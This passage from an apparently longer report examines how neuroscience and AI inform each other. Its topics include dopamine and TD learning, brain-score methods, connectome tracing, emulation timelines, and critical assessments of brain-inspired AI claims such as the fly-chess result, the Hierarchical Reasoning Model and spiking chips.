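V(t) = average of [r(t) + γr(t + 1) + γ²r(t + 2) + …]

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its size, and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent. The learner would have to wait until the end of the trial to check V(t) against the rewards themselves. TD learning avoids the wait by checking each prediction against the next one:

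δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

This δ, the prediction error, is the reward plus the discounted next value, minus the current value. The learner corrects V(t) by adding a fraction of δ to it.

Suppose a light comes on at step 1, nothing happens at step 2, and juice worth 1 arrives at step 3. All predictions start at zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, the animal adds the whole error to its prediction each time. The value before the light stays at zero because the animal can't predict when the next light will come on.

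| Trial | Error before the light (felt as it appears) | Error at step 1, light | Error at step 2, pause | Error at step 3, juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, juice withheld | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, so the error is 1 and V(3) becomes 1. On the second trial the learner expects the juice once it reaches step 3, and the error moves to step 2, where it is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The error moves back one step on each trial until only the light is surprising. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at step 3 is 0 − 1 = −1.

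Schultz had recorded the same pattern in monkeys. Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and send signals to regions involved in motivation and action. Before training, a monkey's dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the monkey received juice. After the monkey had trained for several days to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on, the neurons responded to the light and no longer to the juice. When the juice did not come, their firing fell well below its normal rate exactly when the juice was due. Between 55 and 80 per cent of dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

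The match impressed people partly because Sutton and Barto had not designed their rule to fit dopamine. Neuroscientists in the late 1980s knew that dopamine cells had something to do with reward but could not explain why their responses changed with training. According to *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020), the explanation came from a few researchers who happened to know both fields. It was slow to gain acceptance. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals rejected the first paper on primates seven times before it was published in 1996.

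The theory had a weak point from the start. To predict when the juice will arrive, the model needs a separate adjustable weight for every moment after the light, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might keep track of those moments. Researchers also didn't know which circuit subtracts one prediction from the next.

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) appear to have found that circuit in mice. They activated cells in the striatum, the main target of dopamine neurons, using optogenetics, which genetically modifies neurons so that light can switch them on. Dopamine neurons fired more when the stimulation began, less when it stopped, and slightly below their normal rate while it held steady. The equation predicts this slight drop too, since with no reward and a constant V the error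 is γV − V, which is a small negative number whenever γ is less than 1. The mice had no training, so the subtraction seems to be built into the wiring. In a second preprint, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) found that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to create signals of expected reward in the cells downstream.

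A newer experiment poses a serious problem for the theory. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a short tone meant sugar water. One group waited about a minute between trials and the other about ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the second only 8.8, so both learned after about the same total time, despite the tenfold difference in trials. A modeller can reproduce this by making the learning rate ten times higher when rewards are ten times rarer, but nothing in TD learning requires this. Burke and colleagues propose instead that a reward makes the animal look back for whatever came before it. Even if they are right, dopamine neurons might still compute something very like δ. Campbell and colleagues tested what signal the circuit produces, and the disagreement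 is mostly about how animals learn from that signal.

### Distributional reinforcement learning

Ordinary TD learning predicts the average reward, which can be misleading. If a jump is equally likely to earn 10 points or nothing, the average is 5, a score that never occurs. In 2017 DeepMind researchers published a method called distributional reinforcement learning, which learns how likely each possible reward is.

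One version needs only a small change to TD learning. The program keeps many predictions, which differ in how heavily they weight good and bad surprises. A prediction that weights them equally settles at 5. One that weights good surprises three times as heavily as bad ones settles where 3 × (10 − V) = V, which is 7.5, and one that does the reverse settles at 2.5. With enough of these optimistic and pessimistic predictions, the program can reconstruct the full distribution. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the change can double or more than double the performance of deep learning systems.

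Dabney and colleagues asked whether dopamine neurons do the same thing. Under ordinary TD learning, all dopamine neurons should agree about whether a reward is better or worse than expected, but under the distributional version they should disagree in a consistent way. In the example above, a reward of 5 is better than the pessimistic prediction and worse than the optimistic one.

Dabney and colleagues tested this on existing recordings from a Harvard laboratory. Six mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. When the drop was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it. To check that these differences weren't just noise, the researchers used half of the trials to estimate the drop size at which each neuron switched from a negative to a positive response. These estimates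 correlated with those from the other half (r = 0.58). Neurons that reacted more strongly to good surprises also switched at larger drops, as the theory requires.

In a second experiment, five other mice smelled odours that signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent probability of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50 per cent odour as if the probability were higher, and 9 as if it were lower. Chance alone would have produced about 3 such neurons in total.

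These samples are small, and the Harvard laboratory had recorded most of the cells in different sessions, so changes in a mouse's mood from day to day might explain some of the differences. Dabney and colleagues checked how often the mice had licked the spout in anticipation, and found no link with a neuron's optimism. Later studies mostly support the idea. Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, found the same signs in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys, but not in two neighbouring regions where fewer cells signalled prediction errors. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, showed that neurons in the mouse striatum represent how variable a reward is. When they destroyed the dopamine inputs, that information became disorganised while information about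 the average survived. This experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect.

Dabney and Kurth-Nelson say the discovery gives them more confidence that AI research is on the right track. But the discovery can hardly have sped up the development of this method, which was already beating its rivals at Atari games before anyone looked for it in mice. It did help neuroscience by raising new questions. For instance, researchers at the Champalimaud Foundation (2025) in Portugal went on to ask whether different dopamine neurons track different features of a future reward, including its timing as well as its size.

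### Networks as models of vision and language

TD learning gave neuroscientists an equation to look for in the brain, and trained networks give them a working system whose internal activity they can compare with the brain's. Researchers usually do this by showing the same pictures to an animal and a network. For each recorded neuron, they find the weighted sum of the network's unit activations that best matches the neuron's responses to some of the pictures, then test how well that sum predicts its responses to the rest.

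In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared a convolutional network with recordings from monkeys viewing 5,760 images. They had trained the network to recognise objects without using any brain data. Its last layer accounted for about half of the explainable variation in responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and an earlier layer best matched an earlier visual area. Across many candidate networks, those that recognised objects better also predicted neural responses better. This suggested that engineers could produce good models of the visual system while trying only to improve object recognition.

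The relation has since weakened. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 vision networks and reported in 2025 that as networks grew and were trained on more images, their object recognition kept getting closer to human behaviour, but their match with neural recordings levelled off.

Language models predict brain responses even better than vision networks do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the best of them predict close to 100 per cent of the explainable variation in the brain's language areas. It adds that even GPT-2, an early model, predicts brain responses after training on only 100 million words, roughly what a child hears in ten years.

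This figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts only "explainable" variation. A person's brain responds a little differently each time they hear the same sentence, and no model can predict random variation. Researchers therefore estimate the share of variation that is repeatable, called the noise ceiling, and divide the share the model explains by it. If a model explains 10 per cent of all the variation and the ceiling is 20 per cent, it scores 50 per cent. If researchers underestimate the ceiling at 10 per cent, the same model scores 100 per cent. Several papers address this problem, including *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026).

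Results also depend on how researchers split their data. Brain scans change slowly, so two sentences from the same passage produce similar scans whatever they mean. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined three widely used sets of recordings. When sentences in the test data had neighbours in the training data, a trivial model based only on which sentences were close together in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. Larger models also have an advantage because they offer more numbers to fit. A 2025 paper co-written by William Schuler, which *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* cites, found that larger models predict brain scans worse than smaller ones once this advantage is removed.

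Few researchers conclude that the match between language models and the brain is an illusion. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) traces it to a few dimensions that models and listeners share, and *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) argues that prediction scores are not enough to establish alignment. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not examined why larger models seemed to match the brain better. A high prediction score shows that a network contains information that is also in the brain, but not whether the two arrive at it in the same way.

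### The dispute over grid cells

The same doubt led to an open dispute over models of navigation. A grid cell fires whenever an animal stands at one of many points that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. In 2018 several groups, including one at DeepMind, trained networks to track position from speed and direction, and found units that behaved like grid cells. The groups took this as evidence that grid cells exist because they are a good solution to navigation.

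Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested the claim in 2022 by training more than 11,000 such networks with different settings. About 90 per cent learned to track their position, but only about 10 per cent of those developed anything like grid cells. The result depended heavily on how researchers encoded the correct answers during training. Grid cells appeared when each target unit was active at one place and suppressed in a ring around it, but rarely when the targets were plain coordinates. The three researchers concluded that the modellers had in effect built the grid cells in through their choice of encoding.

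Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and others replied that they had already published a theory of which settings produce grids, and that most of the 11,000 networks used settings that the theory predicted would not produce them. This is a fair objection to the 10 per cent figure, which in their view mostly reflects which networks Schaeffer chose to train. But they also concede that navigation alone does not produce grid cells, and that a modeller has to add further assumptions, which need support from biology. Researchers who know what they hope to find can usually adjust a network until they find it, so a prediction made before the recordings, as with TD learning, is better evidence than a resemblance discovered afterwards.

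### Tracing neurons

AI can be a useful tool for neuroscience whether or not it resembles a brain. To map the wiring of a piece of brain, technicians cut it into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. A neuron appears in each photograph as a small blob among thousands of others. Someone then has to follow each blob from slice to slice to reconstruct the neuron's branches, and mark its synapses.

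Neural networks now do most of the work of tracing neurons in brain images. Many label each point in the images as cell interior or membrane, and a second program joins up the interiors. A flood-filling network, a type developed at Google, starts from one point inside a neuron and estimates which of the surrounding points belong to the same cell. It then repeats the process from the edge of the filled region until it can extend the region no further. All these programs learn from examples that people have traced by hand, and most are convolutional networks, whose design was based partly on recordings from cats' brains.

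The programs make two kinds of mistake, breaking one neuron into pieces or joining two together. Even rare mistakes add up because an axon, a neuron's output fibre, is very long. A program that makes the right choice 99.9 per cent of the time at each of 1,000 difficult points will trace the whole axon correctly only 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At 99.99 per cent, it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. A seemingly small improvement in accuracy can therefore remove most of the work of correcting the software's mistakes.

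People check the traced cells and fix the errors, which is called proofreading. The FlyWire project, which published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain in 2024, estimated that proofreading took 33 person-years for about 139,000 neurons, or roughly half an hour each. At the same rate, the 70 million or so neurons of a mouse would take nearly 17,000 person-years, and mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace.

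In 2025 Google researchers and their collaborators described PATHFINDER, a program that compares several ways of joining the fragments and picks the one that gives the most plausible neuron. They estimated that it made proofreading 84 times faster in mouse cortex. A gain of that size would cut the figure for the mouse from 17,000 person-years to about 200, which a large project could manage. This calculation is rough because it combines results from two species, but it shows why tracing may soon stop being the main obstacle.

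Other parts of the process have improved without much help from AI. Jain and Lichtman (2026) report in *From Pixels to Minds* that the first map of a worm's nervous system took a decade, whereas in 2021 a team completed eight in two years, a rate forty times faster. They don't attribute this to AI, and better microscopes and automatic slicing probably explain much of it. Jain leads Google's connectomics team, so his optimism about AI is to be expected, but he and Lichtman are frank about how much work remains. Their teams' map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex takes up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) and covers a millionth of a brain.

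A wiring map also leaves out much of what an emulation needs, including the strength of each synapse and the chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave. Biologists have had a complete map of the worm's roughly 300 neurons for forty years and still can't explain its behaviour from its wiring. Jain and Lichtman hope that AI will fill some of these gaps by learning from tissue in which researchers have both recorded the activity and mapped the connections. A program could then adjust the unknown synaptic strengths until a simulation reproduced the recordings. But many different sets of strengths may reproduce the same recordings, and only some of them would make the simulation behave correctly in a new situation.

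### Predictive models and laboratory agents

Researchers can also train a network directly on recorded activity, without mapping the wiring. In 2025 a group that included Andreas Tolias published a model trained on recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice as they watched films. With a little extra data, it could predict how neurons in a new mouse would respond, even to kinds of images absent from its training. An experimenter can try thousands of images on such a model in an afternoon and show the mouse only the most informative ones. The Transmitter's *AI in neuroscience* attributes the first models of this kind to the slow work of agreeing on common data formats, which AI could not do.

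Jain and Lichtman propose that scientists should count a circuit as understood when they can simulate its activity and predict what happens if they silence a cell or cut a connection. Many neuroscientists would object that an artificial neural network can predict a circuit's behavior without anyone learning how the circuit works. But prediction is most of what matters for emulation, so using AI this way could help emulation without producing a principle that AI developers could borrow.

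Since early 2026, general-purpose coding agents have spread through neuroscience laboratories. In The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs*, the head of one laboratory says that within a day its members built a prototype of a complex program for decoding brain data. This alarmed some of their colleagues, and students worried that they would no longer have time to learn skills properly. The laboratory now asks its members to do by hand the tasks that build core skills, and to write separate checks on whatever the AI produces.

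Agents save the most time where a scientist can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, as in tracing neurons or predicting recordings. An agent's answer about what a circuit is for is harder to check. The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* recommends giving an AI system a fixed program that scores every answer it proposes, and describes a laboratory that did this to find better equations for how cells in the mouse visual cortex respond to the angle of a line. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) tested agents on the larger job of writing software for a series of optogenetic experiments on flies. Parts of that software take an expert between days and months to write.

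### Why the two dates move together

If AI speeds up neuroscience, then when AI advances affects when brain emulation arrives. Suppose emulation would arrive in year 40 with AI no better than today's, but very capable AI arrives in year 15 and makes the remaining work ten times faster. The remaining 25 years would shrink to two and a half. A more cautious assumption is that only half of the remaining work speeds up, because scanning tissue and training animals would still take time.

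| Capable AI arrives in | Emulation arrives if all remaining work speeds up | Emulation arrives if half of it speeds up | Emulation arrives if AI gives no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 15 | Year 17.5 | Year 28.75 | Year 40 |
| Year 20 | Year 22 | Year 31 | Year 40 |

Delaying AI by five years so that emulation can catch up would also delay emulation, to the extent that AI speeds up emulation research. The delay would narrow the gap between them by the full five years if AI gave no help, by 2.75 years if AI sped up half of the work, and by only six months if it sped up all of it.

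Tracing software and predictive models are already helping neuroscientists, long before any AI could run a research programme by itself, so AI's help is not arriving all at once, as the calculation assumes. Specialised tools like these are among the few things that could bring emulation forward without also bringing AI forward, because a program that follows axons through electron microscope images has little use outside biology. Their developers still rely on chips and training methods from the wider AI industry, so they depend on the same AI progress they are trying to outpace.

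## Are brain-inspired AI systems gaining anything from the brain today?

AI developers took their best-known ideas from neuroscience decades ago. Some researchers want to revive the practice under the name NeuroAI, and *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) sets out their programme. Its 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the founders of deep learning. They concede that most machine learning research now builds on those decades-old ideas, and that only a minority of researchers draw on modern neuroscience. They call this a missed opportunity, but it could equally mean that modern neuroscience has less to offer engineers than the authors hope.

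### The case for borrowing more

Zador, Fellous and colleagues estimate in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that training a leading language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so one training run uses as much energy as about 14,000 brains do in that time.

That comparison makes the model look too inefficient, because developers train it once and can then copy it. If a million people use it, each person's share of the training energy is 50 kilowatt-hours, which a brain uses in three and a half months. Comparing watts also ignores speed. A chip that draws thirty times as much power as a brain but finishes a job in a thirtieth of the time uses the same energy on it. The brain's 20-watt power use proves that efficient intelligence is physically possible, but it is little help in estimating how much energy any one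 idea borrowed from the brain would save.

The NeuroAI researchers have an explanation for why brains use so little energy. A neuron uses far more energy when it spikes than when it is silent, and even very active neurons rarely spike in more than one millisecond out of ten. Brains also store and process information in the same place, whereas computers move data between memory and processor, which takes far more energy than the arithmetic.

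Brains need less data too. Developers train leading language models on trillions of words, at least ten thousand times the 100 million or so that a child hears in ten years. But the child also sees and touches things, and starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. In their 2026 paper, Zador and colleagues propose copying this head start. Developers would search for a compact set of growth rules that produces a useful network before any training, instead of setting the network's first weights at random.

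Another argument concerns the brain's ability to keep learning throughout life. When someone puts on new glasses, the reflex that steadies their gaze becomes inaccurate. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, detects the error and corrects the reflex over hours or days, then passes the correction to a faster circuit and can learn something else. Developers can compensate for a language model's fixed weights by giving it documents to consult or a longer input, but Zador and colleagues regard these as substitutes for learning.

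The 2022 white paper emphasized embodiment most. It proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver would have to build a dam as well as a real one. The 2026 paper, from a workshop of about seventy people at the US National Science Foundation, still lists poor physical skill first among AI's three weaknesses, before limited learning and inefficiency. In the April draft, Zador and colleagues wrote that AI "cannot interact with the physical world", but by October they had softened "cannot" to "struggles to" and added examples of robots that walk over natural terrain and drones that race at champion level. Engineers trained both mainly by reinforcement learning in simulators.

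Some advocates see brain research as insurance in case AI progress stalls. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) starts from a forecast that AI spending will reach its limits around 2030, with computing clusters that cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. If AI has not reached the human level by then, Koene argues, further progress will need new insights, which may well have to come from the brain. The last step is weak because new insights could also come from mathematicians, engineers or AI systems themselves.

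### The case against

Engineers don't have to build with cells that grow, feed and repair themselves inside a skull, as evolution did. The Transmitter's essay against relying on the brain points out that digital computers easily perform many mathematical operations that networks of neurons cannot. Shared weights were an early example of a method that brains don't seem to use, and the way transformers handle memory is another. A transformer has no working memory of its own, so the program adds each new word to the input and the network works from the lengthened text.

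Remembering things this way uses a lot of energy, and the essay concedes that this has sent developers back to recurrent designs. But the new designs often have little biological realism either, because the developers wanted computation that used less energy and adopted whatever mathematics provided it.

Results from late 2026 support the sceptics on reasoning. In October OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI has not published the model's design, so outsiders can't rule out that it uses ideas from recent neuroscience. But this is unlikely, because Zador and colleagues themselves complain that nearly all of the industry's money goes into transformers.

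Ordinary engineering is also making AI cheaper. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, as Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Cost is only a rough guide to energy use, but a company that hopes to sell brain-like efficiency has to compete with gains of this size. None of these results has much to do with physical skill, where the case for learning from animals remains stronger.

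### Flourish and its rivals

The largest recent investment in brain-inspired AI is in a company called Flourish. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, cites a WIRED report that the company raised $500 million in June at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth came from Bezos, and the rest from investors including Alphabet's GV, Lux Capital and the healthcare fund Catalio. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) had described the talks in April. The founders are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who led work on Internet Explorer and later sold Meta a company whose technology reads nerve signals at the wrist.

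WIRED described the project as a hunt for the brain's "core algorithm". The cortex contains many similar-looking columns of neurons, and if they all perform the same computation, working it out once would explain much of the cortex. Neuroscientists have discussed this possibility since the 1970s without agreeing on what the computation is or whether there is only one. Flourish plans to study columns in its own laboratory, using electron microscopes that can cost millions of dollars each, and reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. This makes it unusual among AI companies and a likely user of emulation research.

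Flourish estimates that a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain, which would be about 600 watts, and wants to cut this by more than a factor of ten. The technology site i-SCOOP gives the target as 20 to 50 watts, which is consistent with that goal. In the nearer term, Flourish wants to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices, and it is talking to a chipmaker about a processor to run it.

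Flourish has no results to judge yet. i-SCOOP noted in June that it had no product, no benchmark score and no finished model. In October, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, still described Flourish only by its aims and the money it was raising. A valuation of $2.5 billion shows that investors think the idea might make money, but it doesn't show that the idea works.

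Flapping Airplanes, the subject of Stanciuc's article, raised $1 billion for a related goal, training AI with less data and computing power. It has no product either. But the method its founders described was to rewrite the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips, which engineers can do without neuroscience research. One founder said that even a 10 per cent gain per chip would be extremely valuable. LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March. Zador and colleagues say only that LeCun's approach, in which a system learns by predicting future states in abstract terms, resembles how infants learn.

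### Where the tenfold claim comes from

Publicity around brain-inspired AI has included a claim that a network derived from a fly's brain outperformed a transformer tenfold. The claim appears to come from *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The tenfold figure refers to accuracy on chess puzzles after very little training, not to energy use.

Yu and colleagues turned the complete wiring of a fruit fly larva's brain, about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, into a recurrent network. They set the connection strengths from the number of synapses and kept them fixed, so training adjusted only the parts that feed information in and read answers out. After 10,000 games, the system solved 59 per cent of the puzzles, nearly ten times the rate of transformers of any size.

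The two systems received different information. Before the fly network saw a chess position, another trained network processed it as a diagram with a line for every potential move and labels for legal moves, captures and defended pieces. The transformer received a string of characters and had to learn from examples how a knight moves. Measuring the fly's contribution would require keeping the diagram and replacing the fly's wiring with random wiring, a test that Yu and colleagues did not report for chess. With a hundred times as many games, the system's score rose only to 63 per cent, so most of the advantage came from having the rules early.

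Another version of the system solved 91.7 per cent of the puzzles, more than a transformer with over four times as many parameters. But this version also used a conventional search program that looked six moves ahead, which the transformer lacked.

The image tests had a better control, an ordinary network whose middle layer was fixed and random. The fly network scored 58 per cent on photographs of ten kinds of object, against 52 for the control, and 98 per cent on handwritten digits, against 97. But the control had no loops, so the wiring was still not the only difference. Yu and colleagues then enlarged the fly network with made-up neurons that shared the statistics of the real ones, and its score on the photographs went up, so engineers may not need the exact map if the statistics are enough.

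Three of the seven authors list an affiliation with the company Pomegranate Intelligence, and a fourth works at Catalio, one of Flourish's investors. These affiliations are no reason to doubt the measurements, but they may help explain how a chess result came to be used as evidence for brain-like efficiency.

A network with few parameters can still need a lot of computation. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes a fly-based network that recognises handwritten digits with 99.3 per cent accuracy and has about a hundredth as many parameters as ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. But the paper's fly-based networks need more arithmetic operations than ResNet18.

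### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

One brain-inspired system has had the kind of test that the chess network lacked. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues presented a network with two connected parts in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, inspired by how brain regions work at different speeds. One part updates slowly to form an overall plan, and the other runs through many quick steps between those updates. The model has 27 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model, and was trained on about 1,000 examples per type of problem.

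Wang and colleagues reported that their model scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The result drew millions of views online. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then tested the model on a hidden set, removed the model's parts one at a time, and published the findings as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The model scored 32 per cent on the hidden puzzles and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary of the tests. The score on the hidden puzzles was impressive for such a small network.

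The brain-inspired two-speed design contributed little to the model's performance. When ARC Prize replaced it with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score hardly changed. Much more of the performance came from an outer loop, which the original paper had barely discussed. The loop passes the model's working answer back through the model several times, and training rewards improvement at each pass. The model also depended on training with altered copies of the puzzles, such as rotated or recoloured ones. It had mostly learned the specific tasks in the evaluation and gained little from training on other tasks.

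Later work suggests the same. The Tiny Recursive Model replaced the two parts with a single network of about 7 million parameters and scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, which gave the work its top paper award for 2025. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that a substantial share of its ARC-AGI-1 score came from answering many altered versions of each puzzle and taking a vote. Such a model also needs more computation than its small size suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that reusing the same weights saves parameters but very little computation.

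A defender of NeuroAI could fairly describe the outer loop as brain-like, since brains are full of feedback connections, and could add that *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) credits the gains largely to recurrence. But repeating a calculation on its own output is one of the oldest techniques in computing, and Wang and colleagues did not learn how to do it from any finding about the cortex. The specific idea they took from neuroscience was the hierarchy, which turned out to be unnecessary.

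Small recursive models have not kept up with large ones, either. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored only 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) by François Chollet and colleagues, so the small network's 2 per cent was not far behind. Eighteen months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, an ARC Prize result that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

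### Chips and language models that spike

Neuromorphic hardware is a more direct test of the efficiency argument, because engineers can measure energy use. In 2022, Zador and colleagues admitted that spiking networks had no "killer application", and that neuromorphic chips saved energy but were far less useful than ordinary chips, partly because they were hard to train. In 2026, Zador and colleagues called the savings "substantial" when few neurons are active, and added that wider use will require software written for spikes from the beginning.

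The reason lies in some simple arithmetic. An ordinary layer that connects N inputs to M units performs N × M multiplications. In a spiking layer, each spike causes one addition at every connection it reaches. If a fraction p of the inputs fire at each time step, and the network needs T steps to produce an answer, the total is:

additions = T × p × N × M

The spiking layer therefore performs fewer operations only when T × p is less than 1. With 20 time steps and 2 per cent of the inputs firing, it performs 40 per cent as many operations as the ordinary layer. With 10 per cent firing, it performs twice as many. The spiking layer's additions take less energy than the ordinary layer's multiplications, but moving the spikes around the chip takes energy too, so a count of operations can't show which layer uses less energy. For example, the phrase "10,000 times fewer calculations", which appears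 later in the Live Science headline *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control*, is not a measurement of energy.

Few measurements exist for language models, and the gains are smaller. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a 370-million-parameter model on Intel's research chip. They reported preliminary results of up to three times the speed and half the energy of transformers on a small graphics chip. The model lost no accuracy when they converted it to the low-precision numbers needed to run it on Intel's chip. Some of the energy saving may come from the model, because its designers had removed the computationally heavy matrix multiplications for ordinary engineering reasons. Isolating the chip's contribution would require running the same model on both kinds of hardware.

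*SpikingBrain Technical Report* (2025), by Yuqi Pan and colleagues in China, describes much larger spiking language models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They performed about as well as comparable open transformers. Given an extremely long input, the smaller model began its answer in less than a hundredth of the time a comparable transformer took, mainly because it used a form of attention that needs less computation. Ordinary networks can use this form of attention too. The spiking scheme left about 69 per cent of the activity at zero, which could save energy on suitable chips. But Pan and colleagues trained and ran the models on conventional graphics processors, so the energy saving remains an estimate.

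### Brain-derived or brain-themed?

Removing a brain-inspired part from a network to test whether it helps can mislead, because the network also gets smaller. A fairer test replaces the part with a generic one of the same size and keeps the training and input the same. If the score doesn't change, the brain contributed only a way of describing the part. If the score drops, the brain-inspired part helps, and the next step is to find out which of its features matters.

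Researchers who work with fly wiring have gone furthest with this method. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) built a network from the fly's visual system, with 45,669 units and 1.5 million connections, and trained it to detect which way an edge was moving. Dhiman compared it with networks whose wiring had been scrambled. In the first comparison, both networks started with settings already trained on the real wiring, which gave the real wiring an unfair advantage. In the second, both started from scratch. In the third, Dhiman also scrambled the wiring more gently, swapping the targets of pairs of connections (A→B and C→D became A→D and C→B) so that every unit kept its original number of inputs and outputs.

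| Starting settings | Scrambled network keeps | Real wiring's advantage in error | Real wiring's advantage in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the real wiring | Total number of connections | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| Fresh | Total number of connections | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Fresh | Each unit's number of connections | 0.0003 | −0.011 |

These figures are from the fifth step of training, and lower is better for both error and activity. The advantage in error disappeared once the networks had fair starting points, and the advantage in activity did too under the stricter scrambling. Dhiman tested only the first ten steps on one small task, so the real wiring might still help later in training or on other tasks.

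Real wiring outperformed scrambled wiring in a larger experiment. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) used the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. They let training set the strength of every connection, and used the same gentle scrambling as a control. On sums up to 100 that were not in the training data, the network with real wiring averaged 92.8 per cent and the scrambled ones 67.9 per cent. On a second task, matching short English descriptions to simulated touches on the fly's legs, the real wiring scored 61.6 per cent and the scrambled versions 44.2 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. In a further comparison with 20 scrambled networks, none matched the real one.

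This is the best evidence so far that a connectome contains something useful for tasks the animal never faced. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) likewise reports that fly wiring does well on visual tasks compared with several kinds of randomised network. There is still no practical gain, since pocket calculators already add perfectly, and Cho and colleagues compared fly wiring mainly with scrambled fly wiring. The choice of control can also change the result, as in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026), where the result depended on how the scrambling treated the boundary between sensory and motor cells.

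Cho and colleagues found one large difference between the real and scrambled networks. In the real fly, about 30 per cent of connections are two-way, meaning the same two neurons also connect in the opposite direction. In the scrambled networks, only about 0.5 per cent are. The next control should keep the two-way links and scramble the rest. If the scrambled networks then perform as well as the real one, an AI developer could use the discovery by raising the share of two-way links in an artificial network, which requires one number from a published paper and no brain map. If the scrambled networks still perform worse, the advantage comes from finer details of the wiring, and detailed maps would be more useful to AI developers than they have been so far.

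## How much would extra money for neuroscience speed up AI?

Even if a fly's wiring contains something AI developers can use, a funder still has to ask how much sooner a particular grant would make AI arrive. By one calculation, $100 million for brain emulation research would make it arrive about a day sooner. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on a guess about how much of AI's progress comes from neuroscience. The evidence for that guess is mostly citation counts and lists of past inventions.

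### What AI researchers cite

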